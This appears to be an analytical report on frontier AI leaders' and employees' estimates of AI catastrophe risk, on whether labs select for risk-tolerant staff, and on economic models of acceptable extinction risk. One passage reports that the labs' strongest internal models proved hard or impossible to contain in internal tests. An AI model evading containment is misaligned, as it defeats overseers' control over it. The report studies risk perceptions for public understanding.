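Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has come closest to giving a low estimate. On 30 July 2026, a reporter on Capitol Hill asked him for the percentage chance that AI would wipe out humanity. According to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026), he called the odds "very low" and refused to give a number or a range.

Altman has sounded more alarmed at other times. Shortly before co-founding OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a September 2026 post, he described two ways AI could go "very badly": humans lose control of it, or one person, company or country uses it to gain enormous power (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). In October he told Vanity Fair that the chance of AI ending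 human civilisation is non-zero, according to a Chinese summary of the interview (赵, *Altman深度访谈*).

These statements are consistent. The greatest threat to humanity can still be very unlikely if the other threats are even less likely, and a very low probability is above zero. Altman may not have changed his mind between July and October, although a reader who saw only the July answer would probably disagree with one who saw only the September post about what he thinks.

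OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has expressed stronger concern, also without giving a probability. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay from September 2026, he recalls realising in 2023 that he would see machines meaningfully smarter than humans in his lifetime. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* quotes his conclusion that no laboratory has solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". These statements are compatible with putting the probability of catastrophe at 2% or at 40%.

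Axios quotes Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, as saying in 2025 that he was "optimistic on the p(doom) scenarios" but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". He may have meant that the danger is large unless people respond to it, and that he expects them to respond. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that he had no p(doom) figure because giving one would imply precision that nobody has. He called the risk non-zero and probably non-negligible.

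Meta's leaders have been less specific. In his July 2025 letter on "personal superintelligence", Mark Zuckerberg mentioned "novel safety concerns" that Meta would have to manage. A year later Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, wrote that AI better than the best people on almost every measure was very close and would bring "unprecedented social and safety risks". Neither gave a probability of extinction.

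Among the leading Chinese developers, no estimate of the risk is widely known from Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, or from the leaders of Zhipu and Alibaba. Their companies' safety work is a poor guide to their views. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces grades that the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks, gave seven developers in summer 2025 for their preparations against existential risk. DeepSeek and Zhipu both scored zero and got an F, but OpenAI, Meta and xAI also got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's D. Musk's stated estimate of the risk is among the highest, yet he runs xAI, so a bad grade doesn't show that a company's leaders think the danger is small.

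Yann LeCun is the best-known AI developer who calls the danger negligible. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start AMI Labs. In October 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that the idea of AI as a threat to humanity was "complete B.S." Lists of p(doom) figures usually put his estimate at less than 0.01%, but that figure is unverified, and his remark to the newspaper didn't include a number.

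LeCun is confident that a catastrophe is unlikely partly because he thinks today's language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. Most leaders of frontier developers can't have the same reason, since they say very powerful AI is close. If one of them privately thinks the risk is low, it is probably because they expect powerful AI to stay under control.

### How far the sorting depends on vague words

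The table classifies these ten people in two ways. The first uses only their numerical estimates, and the second also uses guesses about what their words mean. "Substantial" means an estimate of 5% or more for the disaster the person was discussing, which may cover more than extinction-level outcomes.

| Leader | Statement | Event | Numbers only | Words as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% (September 2025) | Things go "really, really badly" | Substantial | Substantial |
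| Elon Musk, xAI | 10–20% (reported September 2026) | "Doom", undefined | Substantial | Substantial |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "Very low" (July 2026) | AI wipes out humanity | Unstated | Probably low |
| Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI | Full-speed scaling soon irresponsible (September 2026) | None specified | Unstated | Unstated |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | "Pretty high" (2025) | "Doom", undefined | Unstated | Probably substantial |
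| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Non-zero, probably non-negligible (July 2025) | "Doom", undefined | Unstated | Either |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | "Novel safety concerns" (July 2025) | None specified | Unstated | Unstated |
| Shengjia Zhao, Meta | "Unprecedented" risks (July 2026) | Social and safety risks | Unstated | Unstated |
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | No widely known estimate | None | Unstated | Unstated |
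| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | "Complete B.S." (October 2024) | AI threatens humanity | Unstated | Low |

None of these statements specifies a time frame. If only numerical estimates count, two people gave substantial estimates of the risk, nobody gave a low one, and the views of eight are unknown. If statements in words also count, two people gave low estimates, or three if Hassabis is included, and the views of at least four are still unknown.

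Even the guesses marked "probably" are uncertain. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very unlikely" as a probability of up to 10%, so a careful scientist could use that phrase for an estimate above or below 5%. "Pretty high" is just as imprecise, because a 3% chance is small for losing a tennis match but enormous for human extinction. If Altman and Pichai both believed the figure was 3%, one could honestly call it very low and the other pretty high.

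### What a signature implies

In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research charity, saying that the whole world should make it a priority to reduce the chance of AI causing human extinction, as it should with dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. People often cite the signatures as proof that the heads of three leading developers expect a disaster, or at least think one is fairly likely.

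The statement doesn't mention a probability, so a person with a low estimate could easily sign it. A 0.1% chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 8 million lives, which is enough to justify making its prevention a global priority. Pandemics and nuclear war are priorities even for people who doubt that either would kill everyone. Signing does suggest that a person puts the risk above zero, assuming they meant what they signed.

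A longer statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed in July. Its signatories, all employees of frontier AI companies, see "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories include Amodei, Pachocki, Zhao at Meta, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

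The statement asks for the option of slowing down, a precaution with little downside even for someone who thinks the chance of losing control is only 1%. The published number of signatures also keeps changing. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous, and Willison (2026) gives a total of 1,324 a few days later. Neither total shows what share of the people who saw the statement signed it, because neither comes with a count of those who chose not to.

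### Reasons to sound calm or worried

A leader who wants light regulation and hopes to keep customers and investors has reason to play down the danger. Altman gave his "very low" answer while in Washington to discuss AI policy with lawmakers and officials. He may have been sincere, but he also had an incentive to be reassuring.

Companies can also benefit from raising alarm, because it makes their products sound powerful and can justify rules that smaller competitors would struggle to follow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings have led to accusations of hype and "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Altman conceded in the Vanity Fair interview that some people use the risk as an excuse to concentrate power, but insisted that the risk is real.

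Sounding responsible may also help a company hire. In his November essay, Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says competitors then tend to copy the practice. If he is right, leaders at several companies have a reason to express concern whether or not they feel it.

Some leaders may speak hopefully to help prevent a disaster. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling. Anyone who thinks pessimism makes disaster more likely has an honest reason to put the hopeful part of a forecast first or leave out the probability of disaster.

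*Making Sense of the Death Race* suggests two reasons why leaders' stated estimates may not match their beliefs. The first is that some executives may never have deeply believed their own warnings, and that talk of the end of the world won them attention and funding in the years around OpenAI's founding. If so, some leaders who give high numbers are unworried in practice. The second is that people may offer a figure such as 20% when they can't deny a danger but don't want to frighten anyone, in which case their true estimates are higher. The page comes from committed opponents of building superintelligence, and it admits that its account of what executives privately feel is guesswork.

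Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that OpenAI and Anthropic would both have to disclose their risks, perhaps including existential ones, before selling shares to the public. Companies have reason to be truthful in a prospectus, because the law punishes those that mislead investors. But they list risks there without giving the probabilities, and their lawyers have good reason to include remote ones.

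Actions that set a company back are harder to fake than words. Altman told Vanity Fair that OpenAI had held back a model called Astra 6.1 because it failed the company's safety standards. Anthropic has promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving later ones until 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this delay absurdly small compared with Amodei's own warnings. Two weeks would be a strange response to a 25% chance of disaster, unless fear of competitors explains it. OpenAI's decision is also hard to interpret, because a company might hold back a model to prevent ordinary accidents or hacking.

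### What employees say

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Nolan. This is the clearest estimate from inside a frontier developer because it gives a number, an event and a deadline, which no statement from the companies' top leaders does. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His remarks are hard to see as advertising, although Anthropic does benefit from a reputation for candour.

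Hubinger was responding to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but felt locked in a race. If he is right, unworried people are more common at OpenAI, but this is one person's impression of two large companies, both of which he left.

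Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, also replied to Coxon and wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If this held across the industry, the people with authority over training would be less likely than their staff to have low estimates of the risk. Marks was speaking personally and gave no figures, and senior employees may only seem more concerned because they talk about the risk more.

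Other employees see the opposite pattern. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Employees at several frontier developers told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that their leaders would put profit before safety. Marks and these employees could both be right if senior researchers are very worried and senior managers are not, or if the companies differ.

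According to the sources, many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Those models were hard or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want their companies to stop training new models. Staff have also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

The companies didn't dispute that the problem was serious. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. It said it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more work on security.

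Mills gives no proportions. "Many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them, and people who contact a journalist about safety are likely to be more worried than colleagues who don't. Employees may also have doubts about releasing a model for reasons other than extinction. An engineer might oppose a release because criminals would use the model to hack into hospitals, and still put the chance of human extinction below 1%.

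## Whether frontier development attracts people who accept more risk

People's views about AI risk could affect whether they apply to frontier developers, whether they are hired, and whether they later leave. If so, the share of published researchers who think a catastrophe is unlikely is a poor guide to the share among people who build frontier systems.

### A rule for taking the job

Suppose a researcher is choosing between a job at a frontier developer and their next best option, perhaps a university post. Let *b* be the value they place on everything the frontier job offers beyond the alternative, including pay, interesting work and any good they expect the technology to do. Let *p* be the probability they assign to a catastrophe, *L* the loss they think it would cause, and *f* the fraction of the danger they think their own work would add. Under a simple rule, they take the frontier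 job if *b* is greater than *f* × *p* × *L*.

Some people join frontier developers because they think a catastrophe is unlikely (a low *p*). Others have a high risk tolerance because they value the benefits highly compared with the loss. Others are worried and cautious but think that one more employee makes almost no difference.

If *L* is 10,000 times *b*, a founder who expects to add 1% of the danger should go ahead only if they put the risk of catastrophe below 1%. A senior researcher who expects to add 0.1% should join if they put it below 10%. An engineer who expects to add 0.01% should join unless they think catastrophe is certain. Beliefs about catastrophe should therefore keep out more would-be founders than engineers, unless the founders think someone else would build the same system.

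Häggström gives four explanations for why company leaders who know about the risk continue anyway, and each changes a term in the rule. The belief that "If we don't do it, then someone else will" lowers *f*. Confidence that "we can handle it" lowers *p*, and commercial incentives raise *b*. The belief that humanity will be better off if one's own company reaches superintelligence first can make *f* negative.

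A negative *f* means that a person expects their work to reduce the danger, so the more worried they are, the stronger their reason to join. Carlsmith may be an example. His 2022 report put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at over 10%. He later announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was joining the company to help design the character of its AI model, Claude.

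### How small differences add up

In an invented example, 400 of a field's 1,000 researchers put the probability of catastrophe at 1%, 200 at 5% and 400 at 20%. If worry deters people from joining frontier developers, the three groups might join at rates of 3%, 2% and 1%. If worried people join to make development safer, the rates might instead be 1%, 2% and 3%.

| Belief | Whole field | Entrants if worry deters | Entrants if worry attracts |
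|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 12 | 4 |
| 5% | 200 | 4 | 4 |
| 20% | 400 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Mean belief | 9.4% | 5.6% | 13.2% |
| Share with low estimates | 40% | 60% | 20% |

When worry deters people from joining, the entrants split 60/20/20 and their mean belief is 5.6%. Even in the least worried group, 97% stayed away. The 980 researchers who didn't join have a mean belief of 9.5%, almost the same as before, so a survey of the whole field would reveal almost nothing about this effect.

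Both patterns can also occur in one company. Suppose it hires 20 people for its product teams under the first pattern and 20 for its safety teams under the second. Its 40 recruits then split 40/20/40, like the field, even though low estimates are three times as common in the product teams as in the safety teams. A company-wide survey would show no sign of selection, but the share of low estimates among people with a say in training and release would depend on which teams they came from.

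Surveys of belief might not show whether frontier companies attract people who accept more risk. If risk tolerance were unrelated to belief, a company could employ mostly risk-tolerant people, and its share of people who think a catastrophe is unlikely could still match the field's. Worried people who join a frontier company are probably more tolerant of risk than other worried researchers, more confident that they can help, or more convinced that their own part is negligible.

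### How much risk economic growth could justify

A high tolerance for risk is not necessarily reckless. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones works out how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth, and finds that the answer depends heavily on what people value.

In Jones's first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption per person at a rate *g* and ends humanity with probability *δ*. Jones measures the value of a year of life, *v*, in years of average consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6. Another year of AI is worthwhile if the growth is worth more than the expected loss of life, which means that *g* is greater than *δ* × *v*. As people get richer, *v* rises because they have more to lose and need extra money less,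 so society should stop using AI when *v* reaches *g*/*δ*.

Jones illustrates this with growth of 10% a year, a deliberately high figure, and an extinction risk of 1% a year, which he calls "completely made up". The ratio of growth to risk is 10, so society should use the AI until *v* has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

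When *γ* is 1, utility grows with the logarithm of consumption, and *v* equals 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption (today's consumption counts as 1). For *v* to reach 10, consumption must grow 55-fold. That takes 40 years, during which the total risk of extinction is 1 − *e*<sup>−0.4</sup>, or about one in three. When *γ* is 2, *v* equals 7 times consumption, minus 1. Consumption then has to rise by only 57%, which takes four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%.

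If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio falls to 5. Since *v* is already 6, society shouldn't use the AI at all, whichever value of *γ* is right. Raising the annual risk by one percentage point therefore reduces the chance of extinction that someone with logarithmic utility should accept from one in three to zero.

The second model treats the danger as a single gamble that society takes when it adopts the technology. If *U*₀ is total welfare without AI and *U*₁ is total welfare if AI succeeds, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − *U*₀/*U*₁. Jones calculates this limit for an AI that raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, and for a "singularity" that immediately makes consumption infinite. He also considers an AI that halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

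| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, the value of any one year of life is limited, so even infinite consumption justifies little extra risk. Longer lives justify much more, because they add years and the limit applies only within each year. Two developers could agree that the risk of extinction is 10% and that *γ* is 2, and still disagree about whether to go ahead, because only one expects AI to extend life.

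Caring more about future generations can lower or raise the limit, depending on how AI affects the death rate. When Jones discounts the future less, with *γ* at 3 and infinite consumption, the limit falls from 2.6% to 0.9% if AI leaves the death rate unchanged. If AI halves the death rate, the limit rises from 26.9% to 91%, because future people would live longer too.

Jones doesn't offer these figures as advice. His model leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until the risk is lower. It also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, though many people consider extinction much worse. But the model shows that a high tolerance for risk can follow from ordinary economic assumptions, so someone who builds AI despite thinking the risk is high needn't be irrational or insincere.

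In the first model, rich people should be less willing to gamble than poor people, because extra consumption adds less to their lives. This counts against the idea that wealthy founders are unusually willing to take risks, at least if they want AI mainly for the money. But Jones asks what would be best for society, and a founder may also want fame, influence or to beat a rival. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

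### Bostrom's case for taking the risk

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Without superintelligence, everyone now alive will eventually die, and if it is developed successfully, it might cure ageing and disease. Considering only the interests of existing people, he concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

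His simplest calculation compares life expectancies. If a person has *y* years left without superintelligence and would have *Y* years if it went well, launching it raises their life expectancy if the probability of death is below 1 − *y*/*Y*. For someone with 40 years left, the limit is 50% if success would give them 80 years, and 97% if it would give them 1,400.

The calculation treats a person's thousandth year as just as valuable as their next one, and doesn't account for how the gains and losses are distributed. Bostrom uses more complicated models to address some of these problems. When he posted the paper online, he emphasised that it doesn't cover other important factors, including how timing affects the total risk to humanity's future. Someone who thinks the loss of all future generations is the worst part of extinction could accept every step of his argument and still want to wait.

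In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls such acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In his earlier paper, he argues that risking other people's lives requires their agreement. A taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, would at least ask the passengers. A patient can agree to risky surgery, but an AI company would be risking everyone's lives. He accepts that giving every person on Earth a veto would block almost any large project, so he calls for democratic consent instead.

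It is unclear how many frontier AI developers reason as Jones or Bostrom do. Anyone who does might develop frontier AI even if they put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or 20%, so a survey of beliefs about the risk would not identify them as likely developers.

### What is known about founders

Psychologists and economists have studied entrepreneurs' attitudes to risk for decades. Their findings are only indirect evidence about AI founders, because most of the entrepreneurs they studied ran ordinary businesses and risked money, not other people's lives.

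Studies disagree on whether entrepreneurs like risk more than other people. In *Risk Propensity Differences Between Entrepreneurs and Managers* (2001), Stewart and Roth combined earlier studies and found that entrepreneurs were more inclined to take risks than managers, especially entrepreneurs who wanted their businesses to grow. Miner and Raju (2004) replied with further studies that pointed the other way. In *Entrepreneurs Under Uncertainty* (2013), Holm, Opper and Nee ran experiments with heads of Chinese companies and a comparison group. The two groups made similar choices when the outcome depended on chance, but the entrepreneurs were more willing to take part when it depended on competing with or trusting other people.

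The evidence that entrepreneurs are overconfident about their own companies is stronger. *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) surveyed nearly 3,000 new business owners. Of these, 81% gave their own business at least a 7 in 10 chance of success, and a third considered success certain. But only 39% gave businesses like theirs at least a 7 in 10 chance.

If AI founders think in the same way, they may consider AI dangerous but their own company an exception. The history of the companies fits this pattern. Häggström recounts that DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for the benefit of humanity, that distrust of DeepMind helped inspire OpenAI, and that distrust of OpenAI led to Anthropic and then xAI. Concern about AI doesn't reliably keep founders out, and it may have increased the number of frontier developers, because the worry that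 somebody else would build AI badly was a reason to start another company.

### Hiring and departures

A company can change the mix of beliefs about catastrophe among its staff without asking applicants about the subject. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior people had become a smaller share of the company's technical hires, and that hiring managers increasingly valued autonomy and judgment over technical expertise. If the people who meet the new criteria are more or less worried than earlier recruits, the staff's average estimate of the risk will change even if nobody changes their mind. In ESPAI, low estimates were about equally common at every level of seniority, so the shift away from junior staff probably has little effect by itself.

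Departures may matter more, since people alarmed by their company's conduct have a reason to leave. Suppose that among 100 employees, 60 put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 20 put it at 5% and 20 put it at 20%. If half of the most worried group and a quarter of the middle group leave, 85 people remain, and the share with the lowest estimate rises from 60% to 71%.

OpenAI has had several such departures. Daniel Kokotajlo left in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI, and later put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. Jan Leike, who co-led the team responsible for controlling future superintelligent systems, resigned the next month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune that the number of OpenAI staff working on AGI safety had fallen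 from about 30 to about 16.

Losing 14 people hardly changes the share of employees with low estimates of the risk in a company of well over a thousand. But it removes nearly half of those who worked on extreme risks, probably including some of the people best placed to object to a dangerous training run.

Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, so his resignation did not change the number of worried people at frontier developers. Jacob Coxon made the same move, then resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. When worried people move to the company they trust most, low estimates of the risk become more common at the companies they leave. The industry's average estimate can stay the same while one developer's average falls far below the others'.

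Resignations that make the news are a poor measure of who leaves frontier developers, because researchers who leave over the danger may be more likely to publicize their reasons than those who leave because they find the company too cautious. Not all the prominent people who left were worried. LeCun, who left Meta, calls the danger negligible. No public count compares the beliefs of people who left frontier developers with those of people who stayed.

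### Changing one's mind after joining

Low estimates can also become more common at a company without selection in who joins. Suppose its recruits match the imaginary field, so 40% of them estimate the risk at 1%, 20% at 5% and 40% at 20%. If half of the most worried group later lower their estimates to 1%, the staff will split 60/20/20, the same split as if worry had deterred people from joining.

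Money is one possible cause, because employees with valuable shares have reason to hope that their company's work is safe and may judge arguments that it is safe more favorably. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) describes tensions at Anthropic, which was built around the fear that AI could end humanity and is now worth about $1 trillion. Its staff include both effective altruists and people looking forward to its IPO.

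Status and colleagues may matter as much as pay. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) summarises a Washington Post account of how Amodei leads Anthropic through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks to all staff. According to the Post, his output "has established a constellation of beliefs" at the company. Manthorpe's *Notes on Anthropic*, written after months of attending the company's events and talking to technical staff, also describes a distinct culture.

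A strong company culture may make people more worried about catastrophe. Amodei has repeatedly warned about it, so new staff at Anthropic may hear more about the danger than they did before joining. Employees also see unreleased models and failed safety tests, which could raise their estimates of the risk. At a company whose leaders dismissed the risk, social pressure would probably lower those estimates, which would widen the differences between companies even if they hired identical people.

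### Anthropic's staff and the public

The largest published survey of a frontier developer's staff covers their expectations of AI but not their fears about it. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's employees and American adults mostly the same questions in August 2026. They found that 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of staff expected that AI could do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

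*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that it surveyed 1,334 staff from all departments and 10,980 adults. The questions covered AI's capabilities, its adoption, how independently it would work, how much time it would save and whether displaced workers would find new jobs. None of them was about catastrophe, so the survey can't show how many staff think one is unlikely.

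It does suggest that staff expect more from AI, which makes *b* larger in the entry rule. The researchers, who included Jones, used an economic model to calculate the growth in 2030 implied by each person's answers. The median was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public. In Jones's first model, if a year of life is worth six years of consumption, continuing is worthwhile when the annual risk of extinction is less than a sixth of the growth rate. If AI were responsible for all of that growth, the limit would be about 2.9% a year for the median employee and 0.9% for the median member of the public. The median employee could therefore accept about three times as much risk, even if both had the same attitude to risk.

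People with higher hopes for AI are not necessarily indifferent to its harms. Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that this link was very similar in both groups.

The gap could come from selection, since people who expect AI to transform the world have more reason to work on it. It could also come from experience, which is the explanation the researchers favour. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff said it cut a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of the public. Expectations can also change fast. When the pollsters surveyed another sample of American adults in September, the share expecting AI to be capable of Nobel-level discoveries had risen from 39% to 44%.

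To test whether frontier developers attract unusual AI researchers, it would also be better to compare Anthropic's researchers with others who publish at the same conferences than with the public. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds wide gaps between AI experts in general and the public in their expectations for jobs, the economy and healthcare, so some of the gap between Anthropic and the public may be typical of anyone who knows the field.

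### Which way the evidence points

There is little direct evidence that frontier development attracts people who think catastrophe is unlikely. ESPAI found equal median estimates in industry and academia, and the small industry group in Field's survey was only slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, but neither survey separated frontier developers from other companies. Amodei and Musk have given double-digit percentage estimates, which suggests that leading a frontier developer doesn't require a low estimate.

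The case for higher risk tolerance is somewhat stronger. Anyone who builds frontier AI while believing the chance of disaster is 10% or more must either accept a large risk or believe that their own work doesn't add to it. The founders' histories suggest that the latter is common, and they rarely say publicly how much risk they would accept if every rival stopped.

It seems more likely that worried and unworried people join different companies and teams than that all frontier developers attract unworried people equally. Anthropic has attracted worried people from OpenAI, and safety teams recruit people because they are worried. An average across all frontier developers would then obscure which companies and teams have the most people with low estimates of the risk.

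### Data that could separate the explanations

To distinguish selection from later changes of mind, researchers would have to measure people's beliefs before they joined a frontier company. If 60% of future recruits already thought a catastrophe was unlikely when they were students or academics, compared with 40% of their peers, that would be evidence of selection. If the recruits began at 40% and reached 60% after two years at the company, while their peers stayed at 40%, something about the job had probably changed their minds. The comparison with peers is necessary because a new model or a public accident could change everyone's views at once.

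Such a study would need a large starting sample. If 2% of researchers later joined a frontier developer, a first survey of 2,778 people, the size of ESPAI's in 2023, would include about 56 who joined. That is enough to detect a difference as large as 60% versus 40%, but a ten-point gap could easily be due to chance.

Companies could help by letting an independent group survey applicants before they receive an offer. Comparing applicants with the rest of the field would show how people who want to join differ, and comparing successful applicants with rejected ones would show the effect of hiring. Following people who narrowly got or missed a job would give a fairer estimate of how the job itself affects beliefs. The group would also have to keep surveying people who left, or their absence from the results would look like employees changing their minds.

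Wilmers and colleagues followed the same Anthropic employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. The same method could track employees' views on catastrophe through an annual question, provided that managers never saw individual answers.

Each person would need to give the probability of an extinction-level outcome, the highest probability they would accept in return for the benefits, and how much they thought their own work raised or lowered the danger. Without the last two answers, a company full of people who think the risk is 20% and worth taking would look the same as one full of people who also think it is 20% but joined to reduce it.

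## Estimating how many capable builders give low estimates

If the people who answered ESPAI in 2023 were typical of everyone its organisers reached, about 7,800 published AI researchers (42.2% of 18,459) would have given low estimates. Hardly any of them could order the training of a frontier model. Technical staff at frontier developers have more influence, but there are fewer of them and less evidence about their beliefs. The leaders who decide what those companies train are an even smaller group, and there is even less evidence about what they believe.

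### Published authors

The figure of 7,800 could be too high or too low. If people with low estimates were up to 1.5 times as likely to answer as everyone else, or the reverse, the true number would be between about 6,000 and 9,600. The figure also leaves out anyone the organisers couldn't reach. AI Impacts found email addresses for 92% of the people who published at the six venues in 2022, which implies about 21,800 authors in total. If 42.2% of them had low estimates, that would be 9,200 people. None of these figures includes researchers who published nothing at those venues that year.

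### Technical staff at frontier developers

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, covers five leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI (now listed in Epoch's data as SpaceXAI).

Anthropic's headcount is the best documented. *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites the company's share sale filing for a figure of about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026. This is consistent with the pay figures in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). That article gives an average cost of $106,920 per employee per month, and at that rate $1.7 billion a quarter pays for 5,300 people.

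The other headcounts are much rougher. The data vendor Clay's company profile, *OpenAI* (2025), lists 5,527 employees in June 2025. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* found that some frontier companies were at least doubling their staff every year, so OpenAI could have 11,000 people or more by now. OpenAI and Anthropic were still much smaller than Google DeepMind in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* (2025).

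| Developer | Staff | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,300 | Company filing, September 2026 |
| OpenAI | 5,500–11,000 | Vendor's figure for June 2025, with no growth or a doubling since |
| Google DeepMind | 6,000–10,000 | Assumption, given that it was larger than OpenAI in 2025 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1,000–5,000 | Assumption |
| SpaceXAI | 1,000–5,000 | Assumption |
| Total | about 19,000–36,000 | |

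Many of these people have nothing to do with training models. Epoch AI's *AI Companies* notes that OpenAI's total includes support staff whose counterparts at Google may not be counted as AI staff. Counting only technical staff would still include too many people. When Epoch AI analysed job advertisements at the leading developers, it found that the increase was concentrated in technical roles that help clients deploy AI. An engineer who connects a chatbot to a bank's records, for example, doesn't help build the next model. If a quarter to a half of all staff research, train or test models, the group contains roughly 5,000 to 18,000 people.

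There is no known representative survey of what these people think about catastrophe. If their views match those of published authors, between 2,100 and 7,600 of them have low estimates. But people's views on catastrophe may affect whether they enter this work, which could make the share with low estimates higher or lower. If that share could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, the range would widen to between 1,000 and 11,000.

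Older evidence about staff would be of little help, because most of them are new. Around the time of the 2023 survey, OpenAI had 770 employees and Anthropic had 300, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. Anthropic had only about 940 at the end of 2024, so at least four-fifths of its present staff have joined since then, and a survey of its employees in 2023 would have missed nearly everyone who works there now.

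### Leadership teams

If Epoch AI's list of leading developers is right, five leadership teams could authorise a frontier training run in late 2026. A looser definition would add Chinese companies, whose best models are some months behind. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists six of these, bringing the total to 11. Together, the six earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

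Counting individuals is harder because control of a company can be split. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. But a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the board. If each of the five developers had seven people with that much influence, there would be 35 in total.

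Amodei at Anthropic and Musk at SpaceXAI have given estimates of 10% or more. Nobody leading the other three developers has given a number, so between zero and three of the five teams have low estimates. Judging by their leaders' public statements, OpenAI probably belongs in the low group and Google probably doesn't, while Meta can't be placed in either group, so the most likely count is one or two.

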